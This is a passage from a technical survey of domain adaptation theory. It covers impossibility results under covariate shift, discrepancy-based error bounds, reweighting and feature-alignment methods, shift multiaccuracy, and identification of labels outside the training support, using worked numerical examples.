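If both are small, a learner that simply fits the training labels will do well on the test distribution, even without covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues asked whether covariate shift could replace either condition. They count a set of conditions as sufficient if some learner, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ, comes within ε of the best function in H on every task that meets the conditions.

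Their Example 6 shows how little covariate shift contributes. Divide [0, 1] by a fine grid. Training inputs are uniform on the odd-numbered grid points and all have label 0. Test inputs are uniform on the even-numbered points and all have label 1. A single rule, "label by parity", covers both, so covariate shift holds. If there are 1,000 points of each kind, no interval contains more than one extra point of either kind, and the discrepancy for thresholds is only 0.001. But a threshold that fits the training labels is wrong on at least 99.9% of the test inputs. (The thresholds in these examples output 1 below the cut and 0 from the cut onwards, the reverse of the earlier ones.)

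Theorem 2 extends this failure to every learner. The odd points keep label 0, and the even points either all have label 1 or all have label 0. In both cases, covariate shift holds, the discrepancy is 0.001, and the data are identical. All the test mass lies outside the training support, so q0 = 1, and in one of the two cases the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. In each case, a constant function has zero test error. The theorem applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

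The joint error is 0 in one of these cases and 0.999 in the other. So although a learner can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, it cannot use such inputs to determine whether the joint error is small.

Theorem 1 shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough either. A variant of the running example proves this for thresholds. Let training inputs be uniform on [0, 1], all with label 1, and let test inputs be uniform on [1.1, 1.25]. The true rule is a threshold at either 1.05 or 1.3. It labels every input correctly, so the joint error is zero in both cases. The training labels are also the same in both cases, but the test labels are all 0 if the threshold is 1.05 and all 1 if it is 1.3. Every learner therefore has an error of at least 1/2 in one of the two cases.

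Ben-David and colleagues prove the theorem for more general classes, including half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Their proof starts from two examples about reweighting.

### A task that reweighting rescues and one that it ruins

The reweighting method that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proposed in 2009 chooses weights for the training examples that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted training sample and the unlabelled test sample. It does not use density ratios, so it can run even when the training and test supports are disjoint.

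In Example 7, training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Test inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1] and follow the same rule, so they all have label 1. (Ben-David and colleagues write the interval lengths in terms of a small ε, here 0.1.) No threshold fits the training labels perfectly. A cut at 0.7 is wrong only above 0.9 and has training error 0.1, while a cut at 1 is wrong between 0.7 and 0.9 and has training error 0.2. A learner without weights therefore places its cut near 0.7 and misclassifies every test input. Reweighting moves all the weight to the training inputs above 0.9, which have label 1. The reweighted learner moves its cut to 1, and its test error tends to 0 as the samples grow.

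Example 8 changes only the labels of the test inputs, from 1 to 0. Neither learner sees these labels, so each gets the same data and makes the same choices as in Example 7. Now the learner without weights is right on every test input, and the reweighted learner's error tends to 1. The discrepancy is 0.9 in both examples, and the joint error is 0.2 in Example 7 and 0.1 in Example 8. By these measures, Example 8 looks slightly easier than Example 7, although reweighting helps only in Example 7.

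Example 8 breaks covariate shift, so a defender of reweighting can fairly object to it. Inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in training and label 0 in the test, and nobody proposed reweighting for such cases. The proof of Theorem 1 restores covariate shift by interleaving the inputs, as in Example 6. Between 0.9 and 1, the training inputs lie only on the odd points of a fine grid and the test inputs only on the even points. The odd points have label 1, while the even points may all have label 1, as in Example 7, or all have label 0, as in Example 8. Covariate shift holds either way. The joint errors are still 0.2 and 0.1, and shortening the intervals brings them arbitrarily close to zero. Since the data are the same in both cases, any learner, with or without weights, has a test error of at least 1/2 in one of them.

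In the bad case, reweighting lowers the discrepancy from 0.9 to almost 0, as intended. But it also raises the joint error from 0.1 to almost 1, because the examples that now carry all the weight have label 1 while the test inputs have label 0. The learner can measure the fall in the discrepancy but not the rise in the joint error.

### Restoring overlap with tiny weights

In the interleaved constructions, the training and test inputs have no points in common, but the theorems do more than repeat that overlap is necessary. Ben-David and colleagues explain that they left overlap out to keep the examples simple, and that giving each missing point a very small weight would restore it without changing the outcome.

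To see why, suppose the training distribution puts a total probability of one in a million on the even points. Overlap now holds, and the discrepancy and the joint error hardly change. But a training sample of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing no even point, and then the learner sees the same data whether the even points have label 0 or label 1. In at least one of these two cases, its error is therefore at least 1/2 with probability at least 0.495.

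The reply is correct, but restoring overlap weakens the theorems a little. With disjoint supports, the learner fails on the same pair of distributions at every sample size. If the even points have a weight of one in a million, a sample of several million examples will almost certainly contain one, and a single even point is enough to tell the two cases apart. To make a learner fail with that many examples, one has to choose a smaller weight. Because the weight can be arbitrarily small, still no sample size works for every pair of distributions with overlap.

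Strict overlap rules out these constructions. If the density ratio is at most 100, the training distribution must put at least 1% of its mass on the even points, and a few hundred examples are enough.

### Are the constructions artificial?

Nobody expects real labels to alternate between neighbouring points of a fine grid, and this objection has some force against Theorem 2. If the labelling rule on the line switches only s times, any threshold disagrees with it on at most s + 1 intervals, and the discrepancy limits how much the probability of each interval can differ between training and test. With five switches and a discrepancy of 0.001, a threshold's test error can exceed its training error by at most 0.006. For thresholds, then, a small discrepancy combined with a large test error requires a rule with very many switches.

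The basic argument about outside inputs works without such rules. In the running example, f switches once and g switches twice, and both patterns are common. A drug that helps patients above some minimum dose may keep helping at doses above those tested, or it may become toxic, and we cannot tell which from data on the tested doses alone. The variant of the running example that proves Theorem 1 for thresholds uses only two thresholds.

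Learners fail on average, and not only in the worst case that the proofs consider, when the possible labelling rules are equally probable. If a fair coin decides between f and g, every learner has an expected test error of at least 0.1. The average case is more favourable only if some rules are more probable than others. If f has probability 0.9 and g has probability 0.1, a learner that knows this can follow f beyond 1, and errors there add only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to its expected test error.

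*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops this average-case view. It starts from a prior probability distribution over the possible labelling rules and updates it on the labelled training inputs and the unlabelled test inputs. The remaining uncertainty about the test labels, measured as an entropy, gives a lower bound on the error of any learner. If f and g are equally probable, that uncertainty is one bit for each input beyond 1, and no amount of such data reduces it. This approach uses a prior instead of a worst case, and its conclusions about inputs outside the training support can depend entirely on that prior.

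Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to new distributions often works in practice. They conclude that it works because the training and test tasks are related in some way, and that researchers should find assumptions that describe this relation. An expert on the subject should be able to judge such an assumption, which should also have a precise mathematical form and be strong enough to imply a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements.

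### Hardness with strict overlap and a small class

Strict overlap excludes the constructions above but is not sufficient for learning, even when the learner also knows a small class that contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the learner still needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible inputs.

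Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact statement. Let X be a finite set of possible inputs with |X| members. Covariate shift holds. At every input, the training probability is at least half the test probability, so the density ratio never exceeds 2 and q0 = 0. The learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a function with zero test error. Then there are such classes for which no algorithm achieves test error ε with confidence 1 − δ on all tasks of this kind, for any ε and δ with ε + δ < 1/2, if

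s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X| )

where s is the number of labelled training inputs and t the number of unlabelled test inputs.

For ε = δ = 0.05 and inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, |X| is about 10¹² and the learner needs at least 940,000 examples in total. With 100 features, it needs about 10¹⁵. Without shift, learning a class of VC dimension 1 takes about 80 examples at the same ε and δ, up to constants.

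The following construction shows where the square root comes from. Let training inputs be uniform on X, with label 0 on a random half of X and label 1 on the other half. Test inputs are uniform on one of the halves, and the learner does not know which. The density ratio is 2 on that half and 0 on the other. All the test inputs have the same label, so the class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1" includes a perfect classifier. The learner can tell which of the two it is as soon as an unlabelled test input coincides with a labelled training input. Without a coincidence, the data provide almost no information about which is right. With s training inputs and t test inputs, the expected number of coincidences is st/|X|. For 100,000 inputs of each kind and |X| = 10¹², it is 0.01. It reaches 1 when s and t are both √|X|, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably contains two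 with the same birthday.

This does not contradict the earlier result that a learnable class remains learnable under a bounded density ratio. That result requires the class to contain a function that fits the *training* distribution, so that the learner can bring its training error close to zero. In this construction, both functions in the class have training error 1/2, so training error does not distinguish the one that fits the test distribution. Ben-David also distinguishes knowing a class that fits the training distribution from knowing one that fits the test distribution.

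Unlabelled test inputs are often easy to collect, and they can make up most of the examples the learner needs. In the construction, 1,000 labelled examples and a billion unlabelled test inputs produce one expected coincidence. Ben-David and Urner prove upper bounds of this type, which they describe as almost matching the lower bound on the total. In these bounds, the number of labelled examples has the usual dependence on the VC dimension, and only the unlabelled sample has to be very large. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, explains that the algorithm behind the bounds uses the unlabelled test inputs to reweight the training sample and needs slight additional assumptions. She concludes that unlabelled test inputs are provably useful, but that reweighting in general needs unrealistically large samples.

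With continuous inputs, the probability that a test input exactly matches a training input is zero, so the labels must vary smoothly enough for the learner to use a nearby training input instead. Redko and colleagues restate one such condition from the 2012 paper, a margin condition under which the classifier gives the same label throughout a ball of radius γ around any input where the distribution has mass. The number of such balls needed to cover the inputs can then replace |X|, but this number grows exponentially with the dimension.

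Ben-David's slides also contain a guarantee for a much simpler learner, which gives each test input the label of the nearest training input. The guarantee assumes that the boundaries between labels mostly run through regions with few inputs, and that for every set in some fixed family, such as small boxes, the training probability is at least C times the test probability. One term of the error bound shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of training examples and d is now the dimension of the input space. In ten dimensions, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples. The bound also has C in the denominator. In the running example, any interval between 1 and 1.25 has training probability zero and positive test probability, so C = 0 and the bound guarantees nothing.

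## Bounds that stay finite when the supports differ

The claim that a small discrepancy and a small joint error together suffice rests on a bound that holds even when the training and test inputs have no points in common. Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues published a first version of the bound in 2006 and its best-known form in 2010. For every classifier h in the class H,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc(P, Q) + λ

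Here disc(P, Q) is the discrepancy for the class H, and λ is the joint error. In 2009, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the approach to other loss functions, including regression losses.

### Deriving the bound

Let h* be the function in H that achieves the joint error. If h is wrong on a test input, then either h* is wrong there too or the two functions disagree, so

err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*)

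By the definition of the discrepancy, h and h* disagree on test inputs at most disc(P, Q) more often than on training inputs:

Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + disc(P, Q)

And on training inputs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong:

P(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*)

Adding the three lines gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The only quantity this argument transfers from P to Q is the probability that two functions disagree, which is at most 1. The argument uses no density ratio, so it does not require P and Q to overlap, and it does not assume covariate shift either.

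Suppose two hospitals scan similar patients, and each hospital's machine prints the hospital's name in a corner of the image. If a classifier is trained at one hospital and used at the other, every test image is outside the training support, so q0 = 1 and the trivial bound is useless. But if the functions in H ignore that corner and the rest of the image has the same distribution at both hospitals, the discrepancy is 0. The test error is then at most err_P(h) + λ, and λ is small if some function in H is accurate at both hospitals.

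The bound is less useful for thresholds in the running example, where the discrepancy is 0.2. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give such an interval. An interval inside [0, 1] has 0.8 times as much probability under Q as under P, so the difference is at most 0.2. An interval beyond 1 has probability 0 under P and at most 0.2 under Q. An interval that crosses 1 doesn't give a larger difference, because the differences on either side of 1 partly cancel.

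If the true rule is a threshold at 0.5 and the learner has found it, the bound is 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, although the test error is 0. If the true threshold is at 1, all the training labels are 0. A learner that outputs 0 everywhere then has the same bound of 0.2, but its test error is also 0.2. The discrepancy depends only on the inputs, so it is the same in both cases.

Published versions of the bound differ in their constants. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the discrepancy a coefficient of 1, as above. Other papers define the discrepancy as twice as large and then halve it in the bound, which is equivalent. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) mistakenly halves a divergence that its definition has not doubled. For the learner that outputs 0 everywhere,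 this would give an upper bound of 0.1, although the learner's error is 0.2.

The choice of H affects both added terms. If H contains every function, the discrepancy is 1 whenever the supports are disjoint. If H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the discrepancy is 0 for any P and Q, but the joint error λ is usually large. With a true threshold at 0.5, "always 1" is wrong on half of the training inputs and 40% of the test inputs, so λ = 0.9.

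### What the data can estimate

Labelled training inputs give an estimate of err_P(h), and unlabelled inputs from both distributions give an estimate of the discrepancy. With n inputs from each, the sampling error is of order √((d log n + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the VC dimension of H. For thresholds, computing the discrepancy only requires sorting the inputs, but Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that estimating discrepancies can be computationally intractable even for simple classes.

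Estimating the joint error λ requires test labels. The rules f and g from the impossibility argument differ only on inputs beyond 1 and produce the same data, but λ for the class of thresholds is 0 under f and 0.2 under g.

Under g, a learner that has found the threshold at 0.5 has a test error of 0.2, but its bound is 0.4, which is worse than the trivial bound. The bound counts the inputs beyond 1 twice, once in the discrepancy and once in the joint error.

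Most of the literature shares this difficulty. Redko and colleagues list 24 bounds or groups of bounds in their survey and mark 16 as containing a term that cannot be estimated from the available data. The impossibility theorems of 2010 show why some condition of this kind must remain.

### A discrepancy for one classifier

The discrepancy considers every pair of functions in H, but the derivation above only compares h with h*. Later papers therefore keep h fixed:

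disc_h(P, Q) = max over f in H of [ Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f) ]

This version also drops the absolute value, because it does no harm if two functions disagree less often on test inputs than on training inputs. The same derivation gives err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc_h(P, Q) + λ.

Let h be a threshold at s, between 0 and 1. The worst f outputs 0 on all test inputs. It disagrees with h on inputs at or above s, which have probability 0.8 × (1.25 − s) under Q and 1 − s under P, a difference of 0.2 × s. For a threshold at 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and for a threshold at 0.1 it is only 0.02.

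The discrepancy shrinks because a threshold f that outputs 0 beyond 1 must also output 0 between s and 1, where it disagrees with h on training inputs. The smaller s is, the more training inputs lie in that interval. If the learner instead outputs 0 everywhere, a threshold at 1 disagrees with it only beyond 1, where there are no training inputs, so the discrepancy stays at 0.2.

### Making the two distributions look alike

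The bound suggested a method. If the discrepancy is large, transform the inputs so that it becomes small. The learner chooses a representation φ and a classifier that uses only the features φ(x). It minimises

(training error) + α × (distance between the training and test distributions of φ(x))

where α sets the weight of the second term. In the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, a second network learns to tell training inputs from test inputs by their features, while the representation changes to make this as hard as possible.

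Such methods can work even when all the test mass lies outside the training support. In one common benchmark, the training images are handwritten digits from MNIST and the test images, called MNIST-M, are digits laid over colour photographs. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on MNIST alone gave more than 55% accuracy on MNIST-M, adding unlabelled test images raised it to more than 80%, and training with test labels gave more than 95%.

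The theoretical justification is much weaker than these results suggest. Choosing a representation restricts the learner to functions of the form "classifier applied to φ(x)", a subset of the functions it could otherwise use. With fewer functions to compare, the discrepancy cannot increase and the joint error cannot decrease. The method measures the discrepancy and favors representations that reduce it, but measuring any resulting increase in joint error would require test labels.

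Zhao and colleagues give an example in which this goes as badly as possible. Training inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], with label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are uniform on [1, 2], with label 1 below 3/2. A single interval, from −1/2 to 3/2, labels everything correctly. A representation that adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one makes both distributions uniform on [0, 1], but training inputs now have label 1 above 1/2 and test inputs have label 1 below it. Whatever a classifier outputs at a point of [0, 1] is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its error rates on the two distributions always sum to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the training distribution is wrong on every test input.

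For intervals, the transformation lowers the discrepancy from 1 to 0 but raises the joint error from 0 to 1. The bound is no tighter, and the term that makes it useless is now the joint error, which the learner cannot measure, instead of the discrepancy, which it can.

This can happen even when a good representation exists, as an example from Johansson and colleagues shows. Inputs lie in a square centred on the origin. Training inputs fill the upper left and lower right quadrants, test inputs fill the other two, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The learner keeps one of the two coordinates as its representation. Either choice makes the training and test distributions identical and allows a threshold (in one direction or the other) with no training errors, so the learner cannot tell from the data which is better. Its test error is 0 if it keeps the vertical coordinate, but if it keeps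 the horizontal one, it learns that the left side has label 1 and is wrong on every test input.

Matching the test distribution to the training distribution can make even a good classifier worse. In the running example with a true threshold at 0.5, a representation could leave [0, 1] unchanged and map each x between 1 and 1.25 to 4(x − 1), which stretches that interval over all of [0, 1]. The test distribution then becomes uniform on [0, 1], like the training distribution. But inputs between 1 and 1.125, which have label 1, land below 0.5, where the classifier outputs 0, so the test error rises from 0 to 0.1.

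No other perfect alignment would avoid this cost. Half of the training labels are 1, but 60% of the test labels are. If the features have the same distribution in training and test, any classifier that uses them outputs 1 equally often on both, and so its two errors must sum to at least 0.1. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

err_P(h) + err_Q(h) ≥ ½ × (D_labels − D_features)²

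where D_labels and D_features are the Jensen–Shannon distances between training and test for the labels and for the features. (This distance runs from 0 to 1, and the theorem assumes that D_labels is the larger.) The theorem is rather weak for perfect alignment. If label 1 has a share of 50% in training and 90% in test, it gives about 0.07, while simply comparing the shares gives 0.4.

The paper also gives an upper bound that replaces λ with the distance between the training and test labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. This bound does not hold in general. It would imply that aligning the distributions and fitting the training labels is enough, but the interleaved grid from the impossibility theorems is a counterexample, with no training errors, a discrepancy of 0.001 and a test error of at least 0.999. The bound does hold if the labelling rules belong to the function class,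 but under covariate shift λ is then zero anyway.

### Experiments with aligned features

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different label proportions. In all four tasks, test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept rising. This pattern fits their lower bound, although it could have other causes.

Johansson and colleagues varied the label proportions directly by removing more and more digits from the test set. When both sets came from MNIST, the training support covered the test support, so ordinary training should have done well. DANN got steadily worse as they removed digits. With MNIST-M as the test set, DANN helped at first but ended up no better than training on MNIST alone.

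They then kept DANN's representation and refitted only the final classifier, using test labels. The refitted classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on test labels. So the features still contained the information needed to recognise the test digits, but the original classifier had failed to transfer from training to test. The joint error measures this kind of failure.

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, studied a simpler method, which recomputes the means and variances of a trained network's internal features on the test inputs. The method raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but lowered it from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 images with a wide black border. They conclude that the method mainly helps when local image statistics change, as with noise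 or blur, and they call the theoretical bounds "probably vacuous in practice".

Their small example shows how alignment can increase error when the supports overlap completely. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with variance 1 and means −2 and 2, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. Its error is 2.3%. In the test data, seven-eighths of the inputs come from the class at −2, so the overall mean is −1.5. Without alignment, the error is still 2.3%. Shifting the inputs to restore a mean of 0 moves the larger class's mean to −0.5, and the error rises to about 27%.

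### Measuring support instead of distance

A training distribution can cover the test distribution without resembling it, and common distance measures do not account for this. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems using the maximum mean discrepancy, a popular kernel-based distance. This distance was larger in the problem where the training support covered every test input than in the one where a substantial part of the test mass lay outside it.

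Their alternative starts from a cut-off c > 0 for the training density. Where p(x) is at least c, the bound weights training errors by the density ratio, and elsewhere it gives them weight 1. Let A be the set of inputs where p(x) is below c and q(x) is at least p(x). Then

err_Q(h) ≤ (weighted training error of h) + Q(A) − P(A) + (information loss)

Here p and q are the densities of the representation φ, if the learner uses one. The last term is the difference between h's actual test error and the test error it would have if inputs with the same representation had the same label proportions in test as in training. It is zero if φ is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share a representation.

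With c = 0.5 and no transformation, the running example gives 0.8 × err_P(h) + 0.2, which is the trivial bound again. This approach therefore neither reduces the error outside the support nor counts it twice. The bound equals the training error when P equals Q. If the supports are disjoint, it exceeds any possible error unless one adds an assumption about how the loss behaves away from the training inputs, which a second theorem in the paper allows.

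The bound also shows the difficulty with representations. An invertible representation loses no information but leaves the test mass outside the training support. Merging inputs can bring that mass inside, but the information loss can then be positive, and measuring it requires test labels. In the example with the stretched interval, the first three terms are zero and the information loss is 0.1, which accounts for all of the test error. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that, for smooth problems, keeping φ nearly invertible limits the loss.

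### Shift multiaccuracy

The classical bound has another weakness when no function in H fits the training labels perfectly. Write opt for the smallest training error in H. A learner that reaches it has the guarantee

err_Q(h) ≤ opt + disc_h(P, Q) + λ

But λ includes the training error of h*, which is at least opt. With no shift, λ is twice opt and the bound is three times opt, whereas ordinary agnostic learning achieves error arbitrarily close to opt.

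Stavropoulos removes the first term by changing what the learner aims for. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of h is

SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [ Q(h ≠ f) − err_P(f) ]

If this quantity is small, h disagrees with each f on test inputs at most slightly more often than f is wrong on training inputs. Any f that fits the training labels well must therefore agree with h on most test inputs, but an f that fits them badly may differ from h a lot. The definition uses only labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, so a learner can try to minimise the quantity directly. The quantity also has computational consequences for learners that can reject a whole test set.

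Two inequalities connect it to the test error. The first is

err_Q(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ

To prove it, start as before from err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*). By definition, Q(h ≠ h*) is at most err_P(h*) + SMAE(h), and the two errors of h* sum to λ. The second inequality is

SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc_h(P, Q)

where MAE(h), the ordinary multiaccuracy error, has P in place of Q in the definition. It follows because moving from Q to P changes how often h and f disagree by at most disc_h(P, Q). Together they give

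err_Q(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc_h(P, Q) + λ

By calling an agnostic learner repeatedly, a known algorithm can make MAE(h) as small as desired from training data alone, even if opt is large. The guarantee then no longer includes opt.

The classifier may have to make random predictions to achieve this. Suppose that training labels follow a threshold at 0.5 but are flipped at random 10% of the time, and that H contains thresholds in both directions. The plain threshold has a multiaccuracy error of 0.1, because the reversed threshold disagrees with it everywhere but with only 90% of the training labels. If the classifier instead outputs the threshold's label with probability 0.9 and the opposite label with probability 0.1, it disagrees with every f in H exactly as often as the training labels do, so its multiaccuracy error is 0.

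If the test and training distributions are the same, the plain threshold has a guarantee of 0.3 and an actual error of 0.1, while the randomised classifier has a guarantee of 0.2 and an actual error of 0.18. The randomised classifier has the better guarantee despite its higher error because the guarantee also has to cover much less favourable test labels. If all test inputs had the labels of the reversed threshold, λ and the randomised classifier's error would both be 0.9, and the plain threshold would always be wrong.

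Stavropoulos proves that SMAE(h) is exactly the largest amount by which the test error can exceed λ over all possible labellings of the test inputs, including labellings that break covariate shift. In the running example, SMAE(h) is 0.1 for a learner that has found a threshold at 0.5 with no training errors. The test error exceeds λ by this amount when every test input has label 0, including those between 0.5 and 1, which have label 1 in training. If covariate shift holds, this learner's test error is exactly λ.

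### The assumption inside the joint error

All the terms except λ now depend only on training labels and unlabelled inputs. Splitting the test error into its inside and outside parts shows how much of λ depends on labels beyond the training support:

λ = min over f in H of [ err_P(f) + (1 − q0) × err_in(f) + q0 × err_out(f) ]

In the running example under covariate shift, err_in(f) equals err_P(f), so training labels determine the first two terms. The third term depends on the labels of inputs beyond 1 and can raise λ by up to 0.2. For the two hospitals, q0 is 1, so the third term can be anything from 0 to 1. Anyone who calls λ small therefore assumes that some function in H fits both the training labels and labels that the learner never sees.

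## When the function class settles labels outside the training support

If the true labelling rule f belongs to a known class H, the joint error is zero. That alone does not guarantee success, as the earlier example with thresholds at 1.05 and 1.3 showed. Success also depends on whether the training labels leave more than one possible label for points outside the support.

Let S be the training support. The label at an outside input x is *identified* if

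for every g in H that equals f on S, g(x) = f(x)

This definition involves no learner and no sample. It describes what someone could deduce from knowing every label on the support.

### Thresholds and intervals

Take the running example with thresholds that switch from 0 to 1 at t. If t lies between 0 and 1, the labels on [0, 1] reveal it, and every label beyond 1 must be 1. If all training labels are 0, the threshold could be at 1.1 or at 1.3, so the label at 1.2 is not identified. If all training labels are 1, the threshold is at or below 0 and the labels beyond 1 are identified, but they would not be if H also contained thresholds in the other direction. (A switch at exactly 1 counts as unseen, because a training input equals 1 with probability zero.)

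An interval function outputs 1 between two endpoints and 0 elsewhere. If the training labels change from 0 to 1 and back to 0, both endpoints fall within the training data, so every label beyond 1 is 0. If the labels change from 0 to 1 and stay at 1, the right endpoint could be anywhere from 1 onwards. If all training labels are 0, the whole interval could lie between 1 and 1.25. This last case is trivial in ordinary learning, where always answering 0 makes no mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it matters when, for example, someone wants to detect illegal images without any to train on.

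Identification therefore depends on the true function as well as on the class. In the impossibility argument, the rules f and g both change from 0 to 1 at 0.5, but g returns to 0 after 1, so g is an interval. If H contains only thresholds, g is excluded and the labels beyond 1 are identified, but if H contains intervals, both rules remain possible. In the training data, a 0 to the right of a 1 would rule out thresholds, and two separate runs of 1s would rule out intervals. But both classes perfectly fit labels that change once, at 0.5, so those labels cannot be used to choose between them.

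### Identification, learnability and stability

A class can be PAC-learnable without shift and still leave labels outside the training support undetermined, as thresholds do when all training labels are 0. A class can also determine those labels without being learnable. Let H contain every rule that repeats with period 1, with arbitrary labels on the first period. The label at 1.1 equals the label at 0.1, so the labels on a training support of [0, 1) determine all the others. But H has infinite VC dimension, so no learner can PAC-learn it, even without shift.

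Identification also does not guarantee that any fixed sample size is enough. If the threshold is at 0.5, ten training inputs include at least one with label 1 with probability 99.9%, and the threshold learner is then right on every input beyond 1. If the threshold is at 0.999, the learner needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a label 1. The labels beyond 1 are identified in both cases, but no single sample size is enough for every threshold below 1 if the learner must also allow for thresholds above 1.

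The definition requires exact agreement on the support, but a learner usually achieves only approximate agreement. When the true threshold is 0.5, approximate agreement is enough, because any threshold with training error below 0.5 lies below 1 and so labels all points above 1 correctly. For other classes, such as polynomials, it may not be enough. A polynomial's values on [0, 1] determine it everywhere, but an error too small to notice on that interval can be large at 1.25.

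### A range of possible values

Assumptions that do not identify a value may still limit it to a range. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. Suppose f is real-valued, its slope always lies between −2 and 2, and the learner knows f(1). Then f(1.25) differs from f(1) by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Knowing the rest of f on [0, 1] does not narrow this range, because inputs further from 1.25 allow ranges at least as wide.

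A learner that predicts f(1) for every input beyond 1 is off by at most 2(x − 1) at input x, and this bound averages 0.25 between 1 and 1.25. Since a fifth of test inputs lie there, they add at most 0.05 to the mean absolute test error, which would have no bound without the slope limit.

In classification, a range for the label probability can be enough to identify the best label. If label 1 has probability 0.9 at input 1 and this probability changes by at most 2 per unit, label 1 remains more likely until input 1.2. The best prediction is then known for 80% of the outside inputs.

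*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) defines the *extrapolation uncertainty* of a function class as the largest disagreement, within a distance δ of the training support, between any two functions in the class that agree on the support. It is 0 for linear functions, 2Lδ for functions with slopes of at most L, and infinite for monotone functions. With L = 2 and δ = 0.25, 2Lδ is 1, the full width of the range above. Because the measure takes the worst case over the class, it does not show that values on the support determine some functions more tightly outside it than others.

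A slope limit can even identify values exactly inside a gap in the support. Suppose training inputs fill [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], with f(0.4) = 0, f(0.6) = 0.4 and a slope limit of 2. Given the slope limit, the value at 0.4 implies that f(0.5) is at most 0.2, and the value at 0.6 implies that it is at least 0.2, so f(0.5) = 0.2. The other values in the gap are also determined, because the function has to rise at the maximum rate across the whole gap.

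Two training points refute a slope limit if their values differ by more than the limit allows for the distance between them. There are no training points beyond 1, so the training data cannot test the assumption that the limit still holds there.

### Taking the limits from the training data

A user has to get the number 2 from somewhere. Pfister and Bühlmann take such limits from the function itself, by assuming that its derivatives are no more extreme outside the training support than on it. In one dimension, let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes on the support. For every training input x₀ to the left of x,

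f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)

Each x₀ gives a lower and an upper bound on f(x), and the method keeps the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. With several features, it bounds the slope in every direction in the same way. A version of order q bounds the q-th derivative instead and uses Taylor's theorem to include the lower derivatives at x₀. On the support, both bounds equal f, so the method can be used without knowing where the support ends.

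Assumptions with different values of q can fit the training data perfectly and still give incompatible values outside the training support. Let f(x) = x² on [0, 1]. Its slope there ranges from 0 to 2, so with q = 1 the value at 1.25 must lie between 1 and 1.5. Its second derivative is 2 everywhere on [0, 1], so with q = 2 the value must be 1.25² = 1.5625, which is outside the range for q = 1.

No data from a single interval can refute the version with q = 1, because a smooth function can always continue in a straight line with the slope it has at the boundary. Data with a gap can refute it, for example if f is 0 up to 0.4 and 1 from 0.6 onwards. The slope is then 0 at every training input, but f must rise somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

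For a single prediction, Pfister and Bühlmann recommend the midpoint of the range. The expected squared error at x is the noise variance plus the squared distance from the prediction to the true mean, and the midpoint minimises the largest possible distance. Their optimality theorem places no limit on the noise variance outside the support. Without a limit, every prediction has an infinite worst-case error, so the theorem is useful only if one is added.

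They tested the method on simulated data whose support had gaps or missing ends. Ordinary regression methods disagreed outside the support, but the correction removed the differences. They also used the width of the range, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, as a warning score. The error rose sharply after the first 50% of points, those inside the support, when points were sorted by distance to the nearest training input, but stayed low for about the first 75% when they were sorted by the new score. Predictions at a distant input can be reliable if the function does not change in the direction that separates the input from the training data.

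Pfister and Bühlmann ran a harder test on two real datasets, predicting a tree's foliage mass from its crown area and an abalone's age from its size and weight, with intervals meant to contain 80% of the answers. Standard methods achieved this on random splits of the data. When a whole range of crown areas or shell lengths was held out instead, some of the standard intervals contained too few answers. The corrected intervals contained enough, although they were sometimes wider than necessary. These results support the derivative assumption for the held-out ranges, where labels were available to check it. Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that the assumption cannot be checked without labels.

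### When noise reveals the function beyond the boundary

Shen and Meinshausen get more out of the training data by using the whole distribution of responses at each input instead of only the mean. Most regression models add noise to the output:

Y = g(X) + η

They study a model that adds it to the input, before the nonlinear function g:

Y = g(X + η)

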